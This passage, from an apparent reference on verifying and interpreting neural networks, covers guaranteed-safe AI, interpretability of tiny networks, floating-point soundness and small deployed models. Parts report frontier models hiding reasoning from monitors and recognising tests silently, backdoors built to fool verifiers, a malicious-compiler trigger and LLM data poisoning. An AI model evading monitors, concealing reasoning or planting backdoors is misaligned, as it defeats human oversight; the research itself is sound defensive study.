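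Under the programme, a large model could propose a plan, a program or a small controller together with a proof that it is safe, and a simple checker could examine the proof. Nobody would need to verify the weights of a frontier model. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that this lets people benefit from an AI system they do not trust, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. If that works, the size of the model that wrote the proof does not matter.

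Andrew Dickson (2024) objected, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs are about symbols and cannot guarantee that a model matches the physical world. Dickson also argued that the dangers people most fear from AI involve systems that are too complex to model, and that nobody could measure their starting conditions accurately enough. For example, proving that a DNA synthesis machine will never make a harmful sequence would require a model of what every sequence does inside a human body.

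Roman Yampolskiy raised a more general difficulty in *What Are the Ultimate Limits to Computational Techniques* (2017). A verifier can contain errors, so it needs a second verifier, which needs a third, and so on, making complete certainty impossible. In practice this problem is manageable because a program that only checks proofs can be short enough for many people to inspect.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the original proposal, answered the critics in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). According to Ammann, the programme offers guarantees relative to a stated model, not certainty about the world. Engineers in other fields also rely on imperfect models and can add margins for what they don't know. The first uses could be in limited areas where good models exist.

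Both sides accept that a guarantee depends on its world model, but they disagree about how many important dangers people can model well enough. The ARCH-COMP results support Ammann for systems such as cars and drones, whose motion follows known equations, although the VerticalCAS verdicts show that a result can depend heavily on one assumption about a pilot. Dickson's objection is much stronger for a language model that advises millions of people, because the model's effects depend on what each reader does next, and nobody has equations to predict that.

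Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a narrower property. A DNA synthesiser that makes only sequences from an approved list needs no model of the human body. But it would reject many harmless new sequences, and its safety would depend on whoever approved the list.

AI systems have become much better at writing proofs, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed in October 2026 with their computer-checked refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This makes the third part of the programme more realistic. It helps less with the other two, because a proof checker cannot check whether a world model is accurate or whether a specification describes what people wanted.

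### Testing and monitoring large models

Developers of large language models rely on testing and monitoring instead of proofs of safe behaviour. Before release, they run the model on difficult prompts, and specialists known as red teams try to make it misbehave. After release, automated filters check prompts and answers. For models that carry out long tasks, another model may monitor their written reasoning and actions.

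The designers of safeNLP suggest using small verified classifiers to screen what users send to a larger system. The proof would cover the filter, with the limits described above, but not the larger system. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also run it without the filter, which is one of the reasons Wadhwa and colleagues give for analysing the model itself.

Monitoring is becoming less reliable as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves a monitor with less to read. The models have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. The institute concludes that no other method can yet fully replace monitoring visible reasoning.

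## Attempts to explain everything a tiny network does

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network computes from its weights and the activity of its neurons, including anything a model leaves out of its written reasoning. Some hope eventually to explain whole networks. By one demanding standard, the largest network they have more or less explained has 32 parameters, while the smallest in the verification competition has 275.

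Explaining a network is different from proving that it has a certain property. A verifier's proof about an ACAS Xu network consists of bounds on a list of cases. The proof covers only that property and doesn't show how the network arrives at its advice.

### A network with ten parameters

*AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, offers them as test cases for understanding networks completely. Its researchers have spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and pick the position of the second largest.

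Such a network reads one number x at a time and keeps a list of values h, one for each hidden neuron. At each step it computes

new h = ReLU(W · h + v · x),

where W and v are weights. After the last number, it computes a score for each position from h, and the highest score marks its answer.

The simplest case has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second largest is just the smaller one. The researchers wrote an ideal version by hand. After the first number, its neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), whose difference is x₀. After the second, they hold

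ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁).

The score for the first position is x₁ − x₀, and the score for the second is x₀ − x₁. For the inputs x₀ = 0.7 and x₁ = 0.2, the scores are −0.5 and 0.5, so the network correctly picks the second position.

The trained network follows the same plan with slightly uneven weights. The second score minus the first equals a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which neurons are on. The on/off patterns divide the plane of inputs into six regions. In four of them, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the answer should switch. In those two regions, a₀ and a₁ should be equal, but they differ by about one part in 2,048.

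The network therefore makes mistakes only in two thin wedges beside that line, each with an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian. Together they cover 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000, of all directions in the plane. The test inputs come from a bell-shaped distribution that looks the same in every direction, so this fraction is also the predicted error rate, which closely matches the measured one. A verifier checking whether the network always picks the smaller number would find a counterexample in one of the wedges and report that the property is false. The explanation also shows where all the errors lie and how common they are.

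### A test of understanding

The Alignment Research Center treats an explanation of a network as a calculation like this one, which uses the network's weights instead of trial runs to deduce how well it performs. One of the two ways the researchers judge these estimates is to compare their error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. For the ten-parameter network, a handful of operations gave an estimate as precise as tens of thousands of samples would have.

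They also count, in bits, how many coincidences the explanation relies on. A check that could have gone either way counts as one bit. Checking the signs of all ten parameters and the size of four of them adds 14 bits, and comparing the coefficients in four regions adds another 4. Two matches to one part in 2,048 add 11 bits each, for a total of 40. The researchers consider a network fully understood if this total is no higher than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights. They think 40 plausibly meets that standard.

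This second test rules out explanations that only list cases. In deeper networks the number of regions can grow exponentially, and a list of checks on every region would then take more bits than the weights.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The researchers have put substantial effort into three of the networks:

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | How well explained | Accuracy of a version written by hand |
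|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | Fully | 100% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less fully | 99.99% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | Partly | 99%, with 22 hidden neurons |

For the 32-parameter network, the researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of regions to check, which made their estimate about as efficient as sampling. The 432-parameter network has too many regions for this method, so they looked for groups of neurons with a recognisable function.

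Two neurons work almost independently of the others. If their values add up to m when a new number x arrives, one neuron changes to m and the other to ReLU(x − m). Since m + ReLU(x − m) is the larger of m and x, their new sum is the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. For the list 0.3, 1.2, 0.5, the pair holds (0, 0.3), then (0.3, 0.9), then (1.2, 0). Three more neurons compute related maxima, two of them with one recent number left out. Leaving out a number is useful because it lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest.

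That accounts for five neurons. Most of the other 11 have dense connections. The descriptions of the first five are approximations, and the researchers have not worked out their errors. They can say what several parts of the network do, but they cannot derive the 95.3% from the weights. They think a method that did this as efficiently as sampling would be a major breakthrough.

Two readers who took up the problem online described more of the network. One closely predicted the activity of four neurons from the largest number so far, the second largest, and the time since the largest appeared. The other found that removing almost any neuron badly reduced accuracy, and that the hidden values follow a spiral whose angle indicates the position of the answer. Both relied heavily on watching the network run, but the challenge is to deduce such patterns from the weights. Neither account included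 an estimate of accuracy deduced from the weights.

Recurrent networks are easier to explain when their hidden values are effectively whole numbers. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that converts such a network into a finite state machine, which is a list of states with rules for moving between them, and then into a Python program. The method solved 32 of 62 tasks. A network that compares arbitrary real numbers, like the ones above, has no such short list of states.

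### Estimates for random networks

Later work from the Alignment Research Center suggests that a large random network can be easier to analyse than a small trained one. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of a fully connected network with random weights without running the network. On wide networks, these estimates are more accurate than those from sampling.

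Width probably helps because of how random contributions add up. With standard Gaussian inputs, a ReLU neuron in the first layer with weights w and no bias has an average output of exactly

‖w‖/√(2π).

In a wide random network, each neuron in the later layers also receives a sum of many small contributions. This sum is almost Gaussian, so similar formulas remain nearly correct. Training makes the weights depend on one another, which can make the sum less Gaussian and the formulas less accurate.

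The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* launched a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve these estimates. The contest, too, uses random networks. AIcrowd, the co-organiser, says the ultimate goal is methods for trained networks, which it calls "remarkably hard".

The contest entry described in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) shows that a method can score well without explaining how the networks work. AI agents wrote most of its code. On networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, its mean squared error was about 37% of that of the contest's sampling reference. It runs every network on the same 66,048 carefully spaced inputs, chosen without using the weights. Beating random sampling is therefore weaker evidence of an explanation than it might seem. Neither people nor AI systems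 appear to have met the challenge of the 432-parameter network yet.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers have explained some larger networks by a looser standard, under which they only have to find a recognisable algorithm. The example they use most is modular addition, which works like a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113.

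The network places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, where p is 113 and k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. It then combines the coordinates of the two inputs with the rule

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

and its counterpart for the sine, which amounts to turning one clock hand by the angle of the other. The score for each possible answer c is roughly

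cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which is highest when c is the correct sum. The network adds up such scores for several values of k. This is the clock algorithm.

Other networks trained on the same task use the pizza algorithm, which averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, which is half their sum. Doubling that direction gives 4. The score for c is then roughly

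|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is the centre, which gives no direction. The network therefore needs several values of k, so that two numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

Small differences in a network's design or random starting weights can change which algorithm it learns. Some networks learn more complicated algorithms, or several at once. An explanation of one trained network may therefore be wrong for another of the same size trained on the same task.

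Verification is much easier for a network that does addition modulo 113. There are only 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, so running the network on every pair proves exactly which sums it gets right, whichever algorithm it uses.

### Explanations that shorten a proof

When there are too many inputs to check one by one, an explanation of how the network works could make a proof practical. In 2024 Gross and colleagues tested this idea on small transformers that read several numbers and output the largest. The network in their main example has one attention layer and reads four numbers between 0 and 63. They wanted to prove a lower limit on its accuracy, the share of all possible lists it answers correctly.

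Running the network on every list gives its exact accuracy, but there are 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million. Attention gives most weight to the largest number, and the next step copies that number to the output. A proof can use this to group lists by their largest number, their last number and the closest rival to the largest, assuming the worst about the rest. That leaves about 64³ groups, or 262,144. The proof is much shorter, but the accuracy it guarantees is lower than the true accuracy because the worst case does not occur in every list.

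Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network and generally proved a lower accuracy. More faithful explanations gave tighter limits on accuracy. Researchers can therefore test an explanation by the length of the proof and the accuracy it establishes, without relying on whether people find the explanation convincing.

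The shortest proofs cannot check the attention score for every pair of numbers, so they rely on a simple pattern in the weights, in which the score rises with the size of the number. Subtracting this pattern leaves a remainder that looks like random noise in several weight matrices. The remainder's contributions largely cancel when the network runs, but a proof has to use a worst-case limit instead of relying on this cancellation.

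A small example shows how much this can loosen the result. Suppose each remainder is a 64-by-64 matrix whose entries are randomly 0.01 or −0.01. A standard upper limit on the size of the entries, based on how far the matrix can stretch a vector, is about 0.16, or 16 times their actual size. If the network multiplies two such matrices, a typical entry of the product is about 0.0008, but multiplying the two limits gives 0.026, about 32 times as much. With three matrices the ratio is 64. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up as a key obstacle to compact proofs. Interval bounds loosen from layer to layer in a similar way. The build-up suggests that deeper networks would need more complete explanations.

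ReLU layers cause a separate difficulty, because a proof may have to cover every neuron on every input. Later in 2024, Yip and colleagues showed that in networks that use the pizza algorithm, each neuron in the ReLU layer acts like one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve. A proof can use the total area to bound the layer's output without checking every pair of inputs.

The same year, Wu and colleagues studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their explanation led to a proof that guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. The proof ran three times as fast as checking every input, though the time saved has little practical value because there are only 14,400 possible inputs. They could not get a useful guarantee from earlier published explanations of such networks, which shows that an explanation can identify real structure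 in a network and still leave out too much to support a proof.

### Large models

No one has a complete explanation of a large language model, and two leading groups have stopped making one their main goal. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break networks into understandable components and describe how these produce behaviour, but a complete account proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include that models write down less than they used to, and that incidents in which they attacked real computer systems need investigating.

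Some newer tools translate internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that trains two copies of a language model together. The first describes a list of activations in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed signs that the model recognised some tests as tests without saying so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already bases some monitors on such tools but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

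Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic about understanding large models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron directions in a 32-billion-parameter language model have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. Versions of an improved image classifier were also broadly understandable across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions used one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds.

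If these estimates hold up, individual neurons don't become harder to understand as networks grow. But describing each neuron still falls far short of guaranteeing how the network will behave. In the 432-parameter network, researchers described five neurons with formulas and still could not derive the whole network's accuracy. A language model of the size Cammarata audited has more than a million neurons, so if even 2% were unexplained, that would be tens of thousands of neurons.

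### Does assurance need a full explanation?

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explains that it abandoned ambitious reverse-engineering in 2025 and now chooses practical problems on which experiments can measure progress. The team argues that researchers can have a significant impact without near-complete understanding.

Results from small and large networks support this argument. Verifiers settled every competition property of the ACAS Xu networks, although nobody had explained how those networks work. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that individual neurons helped auditors discover hidden behaviours in language models given extra training. The same neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped show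 that most of the "unlearning" methods tested appear to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends full understanding as a goal. It argues that knowing a network's mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on, and points to progress in finding simpler circuits that faithfully reproduce a network's behaviour. This reply is strongest for failures that nobody has thought to specify. A network could have a hidden response to an unusual trigger that no proof about it rules out, but a complete explanation would have to include that response. This advantage matters most for language models, because people can specify so few of the properties they want these models to have, but language models are also the furthest from being completely explained.

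The Alignment Research Center is working on an approach that may not require people to understand the network at all. Its researchers conjecture that an algorithm given suitable advice about a network can use the weights to estimate any quantity at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, presents the conjecture as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. The approach would be most useful for failures too rare to appear in tests. If a model fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests will probably find nothing, but an analysis of the weights might still detect the risk. The estimate would lack the certainty of a proof. The researchers also do not yet have a method that reliably matches sampling on most of their larger trained networks, even though none has more than 1,408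 parameters.

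## Whether a proof still holds on the device

Most verifiers analyze an idealized network that computes with exact real numbers. A device rounds its results, may store compressed weights, and runs code that a compiler has rearranged. Rounding usually has a tiny effect in ordinarily trained networks, but researchers have used it to refute certificates, and an attacker can enlarge it. Tools that check the code itself fail on most whole networks, even many with only a few thousand parameters.

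### Rounded sums

A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but just above that only the even ones. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 therefore rounds back to 16,777,216, and the order of addition changes the result:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

With 64-bit numbers both orders give 1, and the same problem first appears at 2⁵³.

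A neuron may add up thousands of products, and the file that describes a network usually doesn't specify the order in which to add them. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the device handles at once. Two devices can therefore compute slightly different outputs from the same file.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a verifier can give correct bounds on a network's exact output (theoretical soundness) without giving correct bounds on every output the device could produce (practical soundness). Interval bounds cover the device's output if the verifier follows the device's order of operations, precision and rounding rules. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find one that gives an extreme result, which they suspect is NP-hard.

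### Certificates that rounding breaks

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found counterexamples to the results of two verifiers. They looked for inputs whose distance from the point where the answer changes was almost exactly the perturbation radius, so that a small rounding error was enough to break the guarantee. Zombori and colleagues (2021) built a network with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, and a complete verifier still declared the network robust. Their attack exploited rounding in the verifier's optimisation software.

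Szász and colleagues instead used the device as the backdoor's trigger. They gave a small digit classifier extra neurons that compute sums like the one above and switch the backdoor on or off depending on the result. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly with 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% with 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a GPU, classified 0.11% correctly when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

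They then ran ten verifier set-ups on these networks, including several from the CROWN family. All ten missed the backdoor that depended on precision, and six missed one that depended on the order of addition. All ten also missed a harder version, in which the neuron adds 512 ones, then adds and subtracts a number so large that adding 1 to it has no effect. The sum is 512 in that order, but 0 if the large number is added first. None of the eight software and hardware combinations they tried triggered this backdoor, so it is weaker evidence of a practical danger than the other two.

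An attacker designed all of these networks. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) instead tested a certifier on three ordinarily trained image classifiers. Other researchers had formally verified the certifier, which computes without rounding and issues the kind of certificate described earlier, based on comparing a classifier's margin with its Lipschitz constant. Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii people normally use, 0.141 to 0.3, Murray searched through nearby images and found none.

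Murray then added one million to every neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect again at the output. With exact arithmetic, this would change almost nothing. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 0.03 and then subtracting it gives 0. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000, but Murray found a counterexample within the radius for 24 of those. The same alteration produced 370 false certificates on a classifier of colour photographs.

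Rounding is therefore unlikely to invalidate many robustness certificates at ordinary radii if the network comes from a trusted source. There is less reason for confidence in a network from an unknown source, because the certifier cannot distinguish the altered version from the original.

### Counterexamples that depend on the hardware

Rounding also affects verdicts that a property is violated. While preparing the results of the 2025 verification competition, the organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues note that this had not come up in earlier years, so the organisers scored the competition under the two rules described earlier, one with no tolerance and one with a small tolerance.

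Wu (2025), writing for the organisers in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that the choice of whether to apply the tolerance only swapped fifth and sixth place. It had more effect on individual answers, because 12 more of NeuralSAT's reported proofs and 18 more of CORA's counted as errors with the tolerance.

Ladner and colleagues explain that allowing a tolerance relaxes a property's conditions, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed one. For 2026 the organisers therefore fixed the software version on which they replay counterexamples and adopted the stricter rule described earlier. This makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but the reference software also rounds, so the network may still behave differently on another device.

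### Allowing for rounding in the proof

A verifier can include rounding in its calculation. Murray's method keeps the Lipschitz constant K of the idealized network and adds a limit E on how far rounding can move the margin, both at the original input and at any other input within the radius. The certificate then requires

margin > K · ε + E.

A larger K would not work instead, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The check takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a calculation of at most a few minutes for each network. Murray proved the underlying theory in Rocq, a system for computer-checked proofs, but the program that runs the check is unverified.

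To measure the effect of size, Murray trained networks with five hidden layers on the same physics task and varied only their width. Rounding lowered the share of inputs with a certificate by 0.42 percentage points at a width of 128 neurons (about 69,000 weights) and by 5.93 points at 1,024 neurons (4.2 million weights). Measuring each network's rounding errors in advance, by also running it in 64-bit arithmetic, reduced this drop to at most 1.4 points.

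The task mattered more than the network's width. On colour photographs, allowing for rounding cut the certified share from 46.1% to 18.9%, or to 33.0% when the advance measurements were used. A network with the same hidden layers lost only 1.2 points on handwritten characters. Murray attributes the difference to the size of the inputs relative to the radius. Each photograph has 3,072 values, which makes the input vector long and the possible rounding error large.

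Numerical precision mattered most. The method lost no certificates to rounding with 64-bit arithmetic, but it certified nothing on any network with 16-bit arithmetic. Chips built for neural networks often use 16 bits or fewer.

### Checking the code itself

Another approach is to verify the program the device will run. Engineers already use software verifiers to find bugs in C programs or prove their absence, and these tools can follow the exact rules of floating-point arithmetic. They can therefore detect when a property holds for a function but not for the code that implements it. For example, the activation function x/(|x| + 1) never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and 0.93749994 for a slightly larger x.

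In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, researchers ran eight such verifiers on 912 small C programs, with 15 minutes of processor time for each. They knew in advance which properties should hold. The table shows how often the tools were right on single layers and on whole networks:

| Program | Size | Solved by the average tool | Most solved by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
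| Single layers | 2 to 10 values | 42% | 72 of 86 |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 2 layers of 4 to 24 neurons | 9.8% | 55 of 108 |
| Networks that encode logical formulas | 1 layer of 15 to 1,152 neurons | 7.6% | 41 of 96 |
| Networks that approximate a polynomial | 1 to 4 layers of 4 to 1,024 neurons | 6.6% | 45 of 96 |
| Recurrent memory networks | 4 to 64 neurons, 1 to 4 steps | 5.9% | 36 of 80 |
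| Controllers | 2 layers of 64 to 256 neurons | 3% | 80 of 296 |
| Models of how a physical system evolves | 2 to 3 layers of 32 to 64 neurons | 0% | 0 of 35 |

The averages are low partly because several tools solved no whole networks. CBMC produced all the best results for whole networks. It was right on 371 of the 912 programs and wrong on 121, and all its errors were false alarms. ESBMC made no errors but solved only 162 programs. The networks that encode logical formulas have up to about 170,000 parameters, and ESBMC solved none of those with more than about 700.

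The last two groups came from the 2022 verification competition, where verifiers that assume exact arithmetic had already handled them. Exact arithmetic makes a network much easier to analyse because a verifier can treat a whole layer as one linear formula instead of following the rounding of every multiplication and addition. Size currently limits code-level verification at a scale where ordinary verifiers have little trouble.

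Translating those two groups into C also gave a rough measure of how often exact arithmetic leads to the wrong verdict. The researchers could reproduce a violation in the C program for 206 of the 208 properties with known counterexamples.

On the same benchmark, the 2025 version of ESBMC solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, while the 2026 version made no errors but solved only 114.

### Compressed weights and compiled networks

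Quantization can change a network's numbers far more than ordinary rounding does. The second network at the start of this reference shows why a quantized network needs its own proof. With both inputs between 4 and 6, its output provably stays below 6.1. Suppose a device stores each weight and bias in 4 bits, in steps of ¼. The network becomes

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.25·ReLU(0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂) + 0.75·ReLU(1.25x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

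For the inputs 6 and 6, the original outputs about 6.02 and the compressed version outputs 6.375. The compressed version therefore violates the property, although the proof about the original is still correct.

An engineer can verify the compressed network directly, or prove a bound on how far its output can differ from the original's. The second method works only if the original proof's margin is larger than that bound. Here the original output can come within 0.07 of the limit, and compression moved it by 0.35, so the second method fails. Murray notes that existing methods for comparing a network with its quantized version also assume exact arithmetic, so they leave out rounding during the calculation.

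Quantization can also stop the order of addition from affecting the result, if the device uses only whole numbers and none grows too large to store. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which has this property and a bounded rounding error, as a possible route to practically sound verification. However, verification remains NP-hard at low precision.

The compiler can also introduce differences, because it may merge or reorder operations when it turns the network file into machine code. Childress and colleagues describe an attack called ImpNet, in which a malicious compiler adds a hidden trigger. The network's accuracy on ordinary inputs does not change, and finding the trigger requires reverse-engineering the compiled code. Proofs about the original file would not cover the trigger. Software verifiers also cannot easily confirm that two versions of a calculation agree. In earlier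 work, the verifiers could not prove that different ways of multiplying matrices were equivalent beyond a size of 10 × 10 × 10.

An engineer can check the smallest systems more simply, by running the finished device on every possible input. A device with two 8-bit inputs can receive only 65,536 different combinations. This check covers rounding, compression and the compiler together, provided that the device always responds to the same input in the same way. But five 8-bit inputs allow about 1.1 trillion combinations, and no one could try every possible image.

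### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is a program, so it can have bugs. The 2022 and 2023 versions of ESBMC contained a faulty algorithm that nobody noticed until researchers released an early version of the C benchmark. After the developers fixed it, ESBMC's wrong answers on the current version of the benchmark fell from 295 to none.

Such mistakes are hard to catch, because when a tool wrongly reports a property as proved, the error goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with networks trained to give a wrong answer at chosen points and to be robust almost everywhere else, so that ordinary attacks do not find the planted counterexamples. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the best-known verifiers.

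The 2026 competition included a version of this benchmark. Across the whole regular track, Ladner and colleagues list 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. These totals include reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample, so they overstate the number of false proofs. Agate had the most incorrect results, 955, and its developer found a bug that had corrupted its counterexamples.

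### Proofs that others can check

Unlike a counterexample, a verdict of "proved" normally comes with nothing to check, but some verifiers can now output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes how Marabou does this. Marabou's proof is a tree that records each split into cases, and every branch ends with evidence that it contains no counterexample.

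That evidence can be short. For example, the earlier network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) never outputs more than 1 when x is between 0 and 2. In the branch where the second neuron is off, x is at most 1 and f(x) = x, so a counterexample would need x to be both at most 1 and greater than 1. The checker only has to confirm that the inequalities listed for each branch contradict each other and that the branches cover every case.

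A proof with more branches takes more work to check. At one kilobyte per case, a proof for the small network with 20 copies of the maximum function, which needed more than a million cases, would take up about a gigabyte. Elboher and colleagues note that the verifier also needs much more memory to record the proof and has to turn off any shortcuts that the proof format does not support.

They propose to shorten proofs by merging neurons with similar ranges into a smaller network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. The proof would have two parts, one showing that the smaller network satisfies the property and one showing that the merging was valid. They had not yet implemented or evaluated the whole method. The competition's organisers want to require checkable proofs, but only as a long-term goal.

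Checkable proofs protect against a faulty verifier, but not against differences between the idealized network and the device. Murray made a certifier's certificates fail even though the certifier was formally verified and its calculations were exact. The certificates failed because they described a network that does not round. A proof covers the device only if the statement it proves includes the device's arithmetic.

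## How much scrutiny small deployed models need

Small networks are often the easiest to prove things about, and some of them do jobs in which a mistake could hurt someone. There is a good case for holding a small network to the same safety standard as a large one in the same job, though the evidence that it meets that standard has to differ. Small networks fall outside laws that apply only above a certain amount of training computation. Laws based on how a network is used can cover them, but the European Union has postponed its main use-based requirements until 2027 and 2028.

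### Small networks in use

The smallest commercial networks run on microcontrollers, the cheap chips inside motors, fans and power supplies. Texas Instruments' *Model Zoo Reference* lists classifiers with about 100 to 13,000 parameters for ordinary chips and up to 55,000 for chips with a built-in accelerator. Its detectors for arc faults, which are dangerous sparks in electrical circuits, have 200 to 1,400 parameters, and its motor fault detectors have 1,000 to 4,000.

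The catalogue shows what engineers can use, but not how many devices contain these networks. It does not mention formal verification. This omission is only weak evidence about whether the networks are verified in practice, because a customer could verify one without the supplier knowing.

These networks may also be hard to verify. One design in the catalogue reads 512 consecutive measurements and passes them through three convolutional layers. If each convolution preserves the signal's length, a two-class version has about 4,700 parameters but 6,144 ReLU neurons. An ACAS Xu network has more parameters but only 300 neurons and five inputs. This design might still be quick to verify if few of its neurons are unstable, but someone would have to measure how many are.

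Medical devices are a much larger and more varied group. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in January 2025 that it had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI. Most analyse medical images, so their networks have far more inputs than an aircraft controller. The FDA's public list gives each device's name, maker and date of authorisation, but not how the maker checked the network, so readers cannot tell from it how often makers use formal verification.

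Aviation's record is better documented but consists mainly of research projects. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues (2021), from Imperial College London and Boeing, used a verifier called Venus on two systems developed by Boeing, to find the conditions under which each was safe and counterexamples where it was not. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace applied similar methods to a network for aircraft maintenance. Neither project is evidence that airlines routinely rely on verified networks.

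Language models on phones are small only compared with frontier models. Apple said in 2024 that its on-device model had about three billion parameters. That is more than 20 times as many as the largest network in the verification competition. Its developers, like those of larger language models, rely on testing and filters instead of proofs.

### How small networks fail

The competition's traffic-sign classifiers store each weight as one of two values, which saves memory and suits cheap hardware. Verifiers have found counterexamples to most of the 45 robustness properties and have proved none. These results show that a compact network can be fragile, but they don't measure how often the classifiers would misread real signs.

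Verification has also exposed a fault in an aircraft network. In the slides *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace (2023) describes how researchers used the verifier Marabou to analyse a Boeing network that steers an aircraft away from others. When two aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away, as it should. But it did not turn away from an approaching aircraft at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended.

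Other failures are unrelated to the properties a verifier checks. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals were using. The alarm missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients in the study. It was a form of logistic regression, which is simpler than any network in this reference. Proving that its answer stayed the same under small changes in a patient's readings would not have made it better at predicting sepsis.

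### Poisoned data and altered networks

Attackers can also plant faults in a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported the largest experiments of this kind so far. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

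About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size. The largest model had more than 20 times as much training data as the smallest, so the poisoned share of its data was less than a twentieth of the smallest model's. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

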